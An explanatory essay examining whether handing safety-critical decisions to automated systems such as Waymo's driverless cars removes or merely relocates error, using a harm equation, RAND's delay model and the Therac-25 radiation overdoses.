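# Moving error from people to automated systems in safety-critical decisions

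## Errors, accidents and total harm

Automated systems now make or shape many decisions in which a mistake can injure or kill someone. They drive cars, fly aircraft for much of a journey, flag disease in medical scans and propose military targets. Whether giving them more of this work prevents accidents depends on which new errors this introduces and how much harm those errors do. A common argument for doing so is that accident investigations tend to end at a person's mistake, so machines that take over people's decisions should prevent accidents. Driverless-car companies, for instance, have cited a US survey that assigned the "critical reason" for 94 percent of crashes to drivers. The critical reason is the immediate reason for the last event that made a crash imminent. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) points out that assigning it to drivers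 was not meant to blame them.

When a child steps into the road, a human driver judges the distance and brakes. Other people have already affected the outcome, including the mechanic who last serviced the brakes, the engineers who laid out the street and the parents who stopped their cars along it. When software drives, sensors detect the child, a program predicts where the child will go, and a computer applies the brakes. The driver no longer affects the outcome, but the other people still do, and new people are involved. Programmers and testers settle how the car should behave near a school. Managers choose the streets and hours it serves, technicians maintain its sensors, remote staff respond to its requests for guidance, and officials decide whether to allow it on the road.

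On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was travelling at 17 mph with nobody inside after dropping off its passenger at an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in the queue on the other side and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

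Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact below 6 mph and reports, from the company's own model, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, the human driver's car would have struck her with more than five times the energy. But the comparison starts when the girl appears, so it leaves out that a careful driver might already have slowed down. If two cars brake equally hard over the same distance, one that approaches at just under 16 mph will stop where one that approaches at 17 mph is still moving at 6 mph. These figures are rough because the published speeds are rounded. The collision happened in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph school zone.

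The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is looking at this earlier stage, when people made choices before the car set out. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it said it would examine whether the car showed appropriate caution with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and how Waymo intended its cars to behave around schools.

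### Error, accident, harm and recovery

The psychologist James Reason defined an error as the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal. *What do family physicians consider an error?* lists this among the definitions current in medicine. For software, the goal has to be that of the people who put it to work, so a machine error is an output that fails to serve their goal. Such an error can occur while every component works exactly as its designers specified. Peter Ladkin quotes definitions from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, that allow for this. She defines reliability as the probability that a component performs its intended function, and safety as freedom from accidents or losses. For example, a car that brakes perfectly on every command but drives too fast past schools is reliable but unsafe.

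Leveson defines an accident as an unwanted and unplanned event that causes at least a specified amount of loss. The number of accidents therefore depends on the amount chosen. The Santa Monica event counts as an accident if the threshold is any injury, but not if it is one death. Harm is the loss itself, and total harm is all the deaths, injuries and damage from an activity, whoever or whatever erred.

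Many errors don't lead to accidents. A recovery is an action that stops a fault or hazard from causing an accident, and *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on error and design, notes that an error needn't cause harm if someone notices and repairs it fast enough. Luck can also prevent harm. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped, as state law requires, and sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, but no crash or other harm followed.

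Austin also illustrates error reassignment, which is a change in who or what makes the errors in a decision. A driver would have decided alone whether to wait. Here the program asked for help, an assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer, and the program acted on it. The job of correcting such errors had also moved to Waymo, which had already updated the software of its whole fleet to deal with school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported in November 2026 that most of the violations came after the update and that NHTSA was reviewing whether the remedy had worked. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Error reassignment can reduce or increase total harm, because the new errors may be rarer and milder than those they replace, or they may be worse.

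### Three claims that often travel together

The argument from human error usually contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that people make most of the errors behind today's accidents, that machines doing the same work would make fewer, and that total harm would therefore fall.

Accident investigations provide some evidence about how error-prone people are, but less than they seem to. When people make nearly all the decisions, they also make nearly all the errors, however good they are at the work. Finding out whether machines would make fewer errors requires counting machine errors on the same tasks in the same conditions. Fewer errors also don't necessarily mean less harm. A system that errs a tenth as often as a person but does twenty times the damage per error causes twice the total harm.

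In its 2016 plan for air taxis, Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded directly from this that operators seeking the safest possible service would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a report for NASA, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) objected that this reasoning presupposes that human operators make flying less safe. Investigators have implicated human error in up to 80 percent of air accidents, but hardly anyone collects data on how pilots keep other flights safe. The team argued that without such data, any forecast of an autonomous aircraft's safety is incomplete.

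### The harm equation

The objection becomes easier to handle as a sum, which puts into symbols a diagram that shipping researchers drew for unmanned vessels:

harm after = harm before − R + L + N

R is the harm from accidents that no longer happen because the machine does not make the mistake a person would have made. R also includes the reduction in harm when an accident still happens but does less damage. L is the harm that people used to prevent and the machine does not. N is the harm from new failures, meaning accidents of a kind that did not occur before automation.

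Suppose road crashes in a city cause 100 units of harm a year. Driverless cars then replace the drivers, and R is 60. If L is 15 and N is 10, harm falls to 65. If L is 45 and N is 25, harm rises to 110, even though R is still 60 and people made most of the old errors. Data on past accidents alone can be used to estimate R, but not L or N.

L is hard to measure because a successful recovery leaves no accident to investigate. Aviation gives some idea of the scale. Holbrook and colleagues report that crews have to intervene to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of flights. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), by the North American pilots' union ALPA, compares that share with the accident rate for jets worldwide. From 2007 to 2016 there were about 629,000 successful flights for each accident, so pilots intervened on about 126,000 flights per accident. If human error contributes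 to 80 percent of accidents, pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for every accident to which it contributed.

The union has an interest in that number, and many of the interventions were surely routine, on flights that would have landed safely anyway. The number also covers every intervention, while L would include only those that prevented an accident a machine would have missed. Still, even a very small fraction of the interventions could matter. Suppose a machine prevented every accident involving human error and caused none of its own, and all accidents did equal harm. Flying would be no safer than before if one in 157,000 of the pilots' interventions had averted an accident that the machine let happen. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, conclude that designers who remove people without first studying what they contribute take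 on risks of unknown size.

N is even harder to estimate in advance because nobody has yet seen these accidents. Engineers have methods for anticipating them, but most are 50 to 70 years old. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete for systems full of computers.

Sorting real accidents into these terms takes judgement. The Santa Monica collision counts towards R if the comparison is an attentive driver who approached at the same 17 mph, because the automated car hit the girl more gently than that driver would have, but it counts towards L if the comparison is a driver who had seen the school run under way and slowed to 12 mph. The border between L and N can also be unclear. If the car in Austin had hit a child, one analyst might have called it an old kind of accident that a careful driver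 would have avoided, and another a new kind, in which a car acts on a wrong answer sent from a thousand miles away. The choice of comparison driver would change the total, but the disagreement over L and N would not, provided that nobody counted the same harm twice.

The equation also assumes that people travel, fly or operate as much as before. More activity would change every term, because it brings more chances for old accidents, recoveries and new failures. In the city where harm fell from 100 to 65, doubling traffic at the same harm per mile would raise harm to 130, and growth of about 54 percent would cancel the gain. Such growth is plausible. Holbrook and colleagues cite a "Law of Stretched Systems", by which more capable technology brings demand for more capacity and a faster pace. Harm per mile can therefore fall without total harm falling, although total harm doesn't account for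 the value of the extra journeys.

### Systems that advise, act under supervision or act alone

The sizes of L and N depend partly on what the person still does. Some systems only advise. For example, a warning light signals that someone is in the road, and the driver decides whether to brake. Errors in such systems include bad advice that the person follows. People tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which is known as automation bias.

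Other systems act while a person supervises. In some cars, for example, the system steers and brakes, and the driver must watch and step in when it goes wrong. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" requires constant supervision despite its name, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The person can still correct the system's errors, but may have to do so after an hour without needing to intervene.

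A system acts alone when nobody has to take over. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, the engineering body whose terms the industry uses. A Level 4 car does all of the driving and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails, but only within its operating domain, which is the places, speeds, weather and other conditions its designers built it for. Driverless operation means that the car drives itself with no human driver in it, though remote staff may assist.

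In such a car, people advise and the software decides, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They do not watch the cars continuously but answer when a car sends a question, and the software can use or reject the answer. Markey's office questioned seven companies, including Waymo, and found that all of them employ remote assistants and that none would disclose how often the assistants intervene. All seven also assured the office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but that did not happen in Austin. Until the companies publish how often assistants intervene, outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety record of driverless cars, good or bad, is due to people.

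### Three views

Those who want to replace human decision-makers expect R to be large and to keep growing. Their reason, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) argues, is that a lesson from one car can permanently improve a whole fleet, while human driving as a whole hardly improves. Those who think automation moves error instead of removing it expect L and N to cancel much of that gain, as mistakes shift from drivers and pilots to designers, managers and remote staff. Those who want people and machines to check each other hope to get most of R while keeping L small, because each can catch errors that the other misses.

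## The case for replacing the human decision-maker

Advocates of replacing people with machines make their case most forcefully about cars. Road crashes kill more than a hundred people a day on average in the United States. "If this was a disease, we would have declared war," the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter in which doctors and nurses asked governments to remove obstacles to driverless cars. They wrote that the safety data had reached "a threshold we cannot responsibly ignore", according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). The signatories relied on a study written by Waymo's own employees, and they also want the government to make every company report comparable figures.

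Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties. At that point, they write, "human drivers will be the moral equivalent of drunk robots". Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that the usual reasons for compulsory vaccination would also justify compulsory use of autonomous vehicles and a ban on selling new ordinary cars.

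### The argument in premises

1. Human error contributes to most road accidents.
2. Much of this error comes from limits, such as tiredness and distraction, that training and policing cannot remove.
3. Machines do not share these limits, and engineers can correct a fault in every machine at once, so machines will come to do less total harm than drivers.
4. Whoever or whatever does less total harm should make the decisions.
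5. Other safety-critical work resembles driving in all these respects. (This premise carries the argument from roads to other fields.)

The conclusion is that machines should replace people, on the road and elsewhere, as soon as they do less total harm than people do, and that any delay after that leads to avoidable deaths.

The case for automation often has the least support when it is extended from driving to other fields. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic evidence such as fingerprints, cites the 94 percent figure for crashes, calls the case for vehicle automation clear and uses it as a parallel for algorithms in forensic work. But a crash survey doesn't measure how often fingerprint examiners err or what an algorithm would miss. Slotkin draws a parallel with medicine, where radiologists increasingly use AI to help them read scans. Because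 the radiologist is still involved, this example supports adding a machine more than removing a person. Aviation also complicates the case for replacing people. A drivers' union points out in its *Robotaxi Open Letter* that the first fully automated transatlantic flight took place in 1947, yet commercial aircraft must still carry two pilots.

### Human limits and fleet-wide correction

People tire, drink, look at their phones and drive worse on some days than on others, and software does none of these things. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023, close to a third of all road deaths, according to *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*, an article by the technology trade association NetChoice. Distracted driving killed 3,208 people in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*.

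Deaths can still fall even though human limits are permanent. Helsinki lowered its speed limits over decades, and in the year to July 2025 nobody died on its roads, as Slotkin notes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. People there still drove, and presumably still made mistakes, but the mistakes had become less deadly. Replacing drivers therefore has to compete with cheaper ways of making their errors survivable.

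Engineers can correct an error across a whole fleet of automated vehicles, an advantage that people cannot match. When a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, engineers can study the recording, change the software, test the change and send it to every car, whereas at best one person learns from a human driver's mistake. In 2015 Google, whose project became Waymo, reported 69 occasions in 424,331 miles when a test driver had to take over for safety. Its simulator indicated that 13 of these would otherwise have ended in contact with another object, and the engineers used the events to improve the software, according to Skeptic.

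A company can also keep all its cars off certain roads while it corrects a fault, whereas no authority could take every motorist off the highway for retraining. In June 2026 Waymo recalled the software on its whole fleet of 3,871 cars and suspended highway driving after 13 incidents in which cars entered closed construction zones. None of these incidents caused a crash.

Updates don't always work, though. Austin officials reported more school-bus violations after Waymo first tried to fix the problem. Each update also changes the software whose driving record the company cites. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out that past results may not hold if a new release introduces a serious fault.

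Supporters of replacement can also argue against keeping a human supervisor, who may stop paying attention and be slow to take over. In 2013 Google was testing a system that drove on highways while an employee watched the road. One employee fell asleep at about 55 mph, and Google dropped the project in favour of cars that need no driver. Sparrow and Howard cite estimates that a person needs at least two seconds, and sometimes more than thirty, to regain awareness of the situation. At 55 mph a car covers about 160 feet in two seconds and nearly half a mile in thirty.

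### The argument from delay

If machines will eventually be safer than people, someone has to decide how safe they must be before the public may use them. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, warned that waiting for perfection would keep "far-from-perfect human drivers behind the wheel". A year later, RAND's report *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, tried to estimate the harm that waiting would cause.

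Kalra and Groves used a model to compare a policy of letting consumers use driverless cars once these were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They made the comparison across 500 possible futures. The model's user chooses how fast travel grows, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, when and how widely people adopt driverless cars, how much extra travel these cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade older ones. The model then estimates deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that it does not predict any of these inputs, so its estimates of the lives lost by waiting depend on the adoption and improvement the user assumes.

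RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the futures.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10 percent better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90 percent better) | By 2035 | From the start |
| Driverless cars cover 80 percent of US miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
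| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting costs about 520,000 lives in this comparison. A simplified sum, which leaves out changes in how much people travel, helps to explain why:

lives saved in a year = deaths without driverless cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are

Road crashes killed roughly 37,000 people in the US in 2016. At that rate, automated cars that covered 5 percent of miles and were 10 percent safer than human drivers would save 185 lives a year. If they covered 80 percent of miles and were 90 percent safer, they would save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit comes late, when the cars are both common and much safer, so starting early matters mainly because it brings those years forward.

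In Kalra and Groves's 500 simulated futures, allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver always saved more lives in the long term than waiting for much safer cars. The difference was often more than half a million lives. In the short term, the earlier introduction saved more lives in nearly all the futures. The result depends heavily on how hard it is to make the cars much safer before people use them widely. Kalra and Groves thought this would be slow and difficult because the software improves with miles driven on the road. If it is quick, the wait is short and far fewer lives are lost to it.

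The RAND report's recommendation was milder than its title. The report, quoted at length in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), concedes that the 10 percent policy "may be too permissive given social expectations" and suggests that a middle ground may save the most lives. Kalra feared that one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless cars. It said that neither the spouse nor those companies had influenced the report.

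Nine years later, people hail driverless cars as taxis in a limited number of places, but consumers did not start buying them in 2020, as had been assumed. Waymo served the public in 10 US cities in early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). NetChoice later counted 11 cities and 220.6 million driverless miles for Waymo. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, so Waymo's driverless total equals about 35 minutes of the country's driving.

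Yet Waymo reports 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers have on the same roads. If that figure is right, the company has passed even the 90 percent mark on this measure with fewer than 4,000 cars. This is evidence against the assumption that large improvements need very wide use, but it doesn't refute that assumption. Waymo's cars did learn on public roads, and they work only within their operating domain, whereas Kalra and Groves had in mind cars that ordinary people would buy and use all over the country.

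The early-introduction scenario is also based on the assumption that deaths would rise with growing travel if people kept driving. NHTSA's early estimate for 2025 was 36,640 deaths, slightly fewer than in 2016. This period covers only a small part of a fifty-year projection, but fewer deaths under human driving would leave fewer lives for driverless cars to save.

Kalra's fear of a backlash partly came true. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The car ran her over and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled towards the kerb. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors eventually wound the company down. But the industry did not stop, and Cruise's concealment probably did as much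 damage as the crash. The estimate of half a million lives depends mostly on assumptions about adoption and safety over several decades, which remain untested.

### The complaint about a double standard

Advocates in 2026 talk less about cars that are 10 percent safer. They believe there is already enough evidence and that the public judges it unfairly. Their principle, as stated in *Skeptic*, is that "the human driver is the control group." Slotkin writes that "we demand machines that function flawlessly" while accepting deaths caused by people as part of getting around. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, made the same complaint in July in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) and asked for "progress, not perfection".

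Slotkin's main example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A fire at a substation put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, but some also asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests came faster than the staff could answer them. People shared videos of cars stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights on. No Waymo crashed and nobody was hurt. Crashes involving human drivers kill about 115 people on an average day, and those deaths did not make the news.

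He is right about the disparity in attention, but the stranded cars were more than a problem of appearances. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told senators that a federal advisory committee had warned of this kind of failure a year earlier. Smith (2026) writes in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that a regional power cut or a large earthquake could be many orders of magnitude worse, and could come when there are far more such cars. He also calls the present death toll unacceptable.

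Psychology explains part of the double standard. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) notes in a review of earlier surveys that most people rate themselves as better than average drivers, so "safer than the average driver" does not impress them. People also lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Slotkin adds that when software causes a crash, there is often no one to forgive.

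But people who demand more safety don't necessarily demand perfection. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites a survey whose respondents expected driverless cars to be four to five times safer than human-driven ones. Four times safer means 75 percent fewer deaths, which is the lower of the two stricter standards that Kalra and Groves tested. Requiring it leads to more deaths in their model, but a machine can meet it and still make mistakes.

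### Risks that a company imposes

People may also have good reason to ask more of a company than they ask of each other. Sparrow and Howard hold that a person's right to impose risks on others without their consent is much weaker than the right to risk one's own life. They use this argument against human drivers, but it applies equally to a firm that sends cars through a neighbourhood without its residents' consent. Most adults who face danger from drivers also drive, so they impose a similar risk on others and get a similar benefit in return. A pedestrian imposes no such risk on a robotaxi company, and the company earns money from the arrangement. The company also holds most of the evidence about how dangerous its cars are. Federal rules make operators report crashes but not miles driven, as Slotkin himself complains, so outsiders cannot work out a crash rate unless a company shares its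 mileage. After Cruise, it is not irrational to want a wide margin of safety and independently checked records.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* describes the same disagreement over a comparison with drug trials. Slotkin wrote in The New York Times that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong. An author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* replied, in effect, that a drug trial with as many deaths as the testing of autonomous vehicles would have stopped long ago. Taken literally, that reply is weak, because researchers compare deaths among treated and untreated patients and do not stop a trial merely because some patients die. But patients agree to join a trial, and independent monitors usually advise on when to end it. The drivers' union is referring to this difference when it calls the public "unwilling test subjects".

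Who bears the remaining harm also matters. Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but argues that few people would find it acceptable, even though deaths would have fallen by three quarters. He therefore rejects the premise that less total harm settles who should decide. He treats positive risk balance, the standard that the system must cause no more harm overall than the people it replaces, as one of several minimum requirements. The cars should also obey traffic law, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, and not shift risk onto an identifiable group such as pedestrians. Once they meet all the requirements, he says, there is no reason to wait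 for perfection.

If a car that would halve road deaths has to wait a year to meet an extra requirement, people it would have saved will die, and they never agreed to the risk from human drivers either. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats this as perhaps the strongest objection to its own field, and answers that society may still refuse a net gain in safety if more cyclists die or the new risk is especially frightening. The people most exposed to such risks may be readier to accept them than this suggests. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, Hulse and colleagues found in 2018 that pedestrians and cyclists viewed autonomous vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did, though few of them are likely to have encountered one on the street by then.

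## The case that automation moves error instead of removing it

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, investigators found that operators' errors had helped to cause it, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Researchers answered that removing operators would only add to the difficulties, as Strauch recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. Since then, safety scientists, who study how accidents happen in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine, have made four main arguments that automation moves error instead of removing it. All four can be tested against the history of a radiation machine that overdosed six patients in the 1980s.

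### The Therac-25

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. The Therac-25 was a cancer-treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat shallow tissue with electrons, or convert the electron beam into X-rays to reach deeper tissue. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current because a filter absorbed so much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the stronger beam came on without the X-ray equipment in its path, the patient would receive a massive overdose. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection.

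On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining entries. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she switched it on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. Harmless stoppages were common, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. Later simulations estimated that the patient, who died five months after the treatment, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

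Within three weeks the same operator made and corrected the same slip with another patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the fault. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. A fast correction appeared on the screen and changed the position of the turntable, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

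Hospitals had 11 Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and three of those patients died from the complications.

### Human error as a verdict

In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. The astronomer Bessel later studied the case and found systematic reasons for the imprecision. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, cite this as an early example of blaming an individual for a failure caused by a combination of factors. They attribute such verdicts partly to hindsight bias, in which someone who knows the outcome can easily see what a person should have done but not how the situation looked at the time.

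The operator in Tyler mistyped a letter and continued after a warning, Malfunction 54, that the manual did not explain. The video monitor that would have shown her the patient was unplugged, and the intercom was broken. An investigator could still have blamed her. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

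Leveson and Turner point out that almost everything that contributes to an accident can count as human error, even a worn-out part, since someone should have replaced it. The label is therefore little help in telling apart accidents that operators cause and accidents that designers cause. They consider the label "software error" nearly as useless.

An advocate of automation can accept all this. If long shifts make a lorry driver fall asleep, the employer shares the blame, but software that does not sleep would still prevent the crash. Hindsight can also make designers look more careless than they were, because critics already know which line of code mattered. The argument is a good reason to distrust "human error" as an explanation, but it does not show whether replacing the person would have prevented the accident.

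### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes two ironies in the approach of engineers who saw operators as unreliable and wanted to eliminate them. The first is that designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble in the plants they automate. The second is that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.

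AECL's designers made mistakes. One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis and gave no reason for its estimate that the computer had a one in 100 billion chance of selecting the wrong energy. But a single case cannot show how common designers' errors are, and Bainbridge had no figures. She wrote that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because the numbers were hard to interpret.

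The tasks that automation leaves to people are often the hardest. An operator who takes over from a failed control system needs more skill than usual, because something unusual has happened, but has had less practice, because the machine does the routine work. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Watching for faults is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. And if engineers installed the computer because its decisions are better than a person's, the person monitoring it has no good way of telling which decisions are wrong. An experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch cites, supports part of this: people detected a system's failures better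 when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored automatic control.

In Tyler, the operator had to decide whether a stoppage was dangerous with very little information. The beam was too concentrated for the chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading and the screen indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator had corrected the entry quickly because she had done it so often, and a slower typist would not have triggered the fault, so lack of practice was not a cause.

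Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to machines that a person may have to take over in an emergency. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but she noted that some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot just stop. A Level 4 car usually can stop, so advocates of replacement would remove the supervisor as well. Removing the supervisor eliminates emergency takeovers, but people still have to do the tasks that the designers could not automate, as Waymo's remote assistants found during the San Francisco power cut.

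### The substitution myth

In 1951 a group of American researchers led by Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better than people, such as routine, repetitive work. Designers have used versions of the list ever since to decide what to automate. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that this method cannot work. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) The method relies on what they call the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. In their view, automation changes the work of the people who remain and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

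Before AECL installed any Therac-25s, it changed how operators entered treatment data. Originally, operators set some values by hand in the treatment room and typed them again at the console, and the computer compared the two. Operators complained that this took too long, so AECL let them copy the treatment data by pressing return. This made data entry faster, but operators now pressed return repeatedly instead of deliberately entering the values a second time. Leveson and Turner report that this change played a part in several of the accidents.

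When automation changes the work, it may also change the errors people make. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, suggested that computer-controlled flight may eliminate the small errors of manual flying but invite large blunders. One pilot in his report described an approach to Atlanta on which the captain turned a knob to preset a heading and also pushed it in, which neither of them noticed. This switched the autopilot from following the runway's radio beam to holding a heading. The aircraft drifted towards the approach path of a parallel runway before the pilot noticed and took over, just as the controller called to warn them.

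Wiener also reported evidence against his own hypothesis. He and his colleagues compared crews in simulators of the DC-9-30, which has a traditional cockpit, with crews in simulators of the MD-88, a more automated aircraft from the same family. They found no statistically significant difference in the severity of the crews' errors, and a second, independent analysis gave the same result. A simulator study could easily miss rare blunders, but the one direct test he describes does not support the hypothesis.

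de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, complain that critics of the list do not say whether a designer should automate a given task, and that their theories are hard to test. They add that Fitts's group had itself urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when these broke down, three decades before Bainbridge. Their complaint is fair, because a changed task may be safer or more dangerous than the old one. But Dekker and Woods do give a good reason to compare the whole operation with and without the machine, instead of comparing a person and a machine on one step of it.

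### Accidents in which every part works

Engineers usually test a component against its specification. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that passing such tests does not make a system safe. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model distinguishes two kinds of case.) Following Leveson, they treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. A system can be unsafe even when every component meets its specification, because the components can interact in ways nobody foresaw or the specification can leave something out.

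One example is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because Black patients spent far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Even if it had predicted costs perfectly, it could still have directed care away from people who needed it.

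The Therac-25 fits this argument only in part, because its software contained coding errors. Leveson and Turner call this unusual. They write that in most computer-related accidents the code did what its designers had asked, but the designers had overlooked something or mishandled some condition. The coding error involved in the Tyler accidents could not have hurt anyone by itself, however, because the Therac-20 contained the same error and injured nobody.

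A Therac-20 used to train students at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when a new class started. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unorthodox ways of correcting entries were setting off the same fault, but the machine's protective circuits were stopping the beam from turning on. The code would have seemed safe to reuse to anyone who judged it by the Therac-20's injury record.

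This argument counts against a common kind of evidence for automation, because a program may recognise pedestrians more reliably than a driver does and still be part of a more dangerous car. The argument gives no reason to prefer people to machines, since people who all follow the rules can also cause an accident together, and it doesn't show how often such accidents happen.

### When the new errors are smaller

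Suppose operators' slips injure 100 people a year in some industry. Software then prevents all of these injuries, but its designers' mistakes injure 30 people a year. Human error causes all the injuries both before and after, yet the number of injuries has fallen by 70 percent. If the designers' mistakes injured 130 people a year, human error would still cause all the injuries, but the number would have risen.

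The four arguments therefore show that we can't infer from the human share of accidents that removing people would prevent that share. But an invalid inference can still have a true conclusion. In the harm equation, the arguments give reasons to expect some harm from lost recoveries (L) and new failures (N), but they don't show that this harm exceeds the harm that automation prevents (R).

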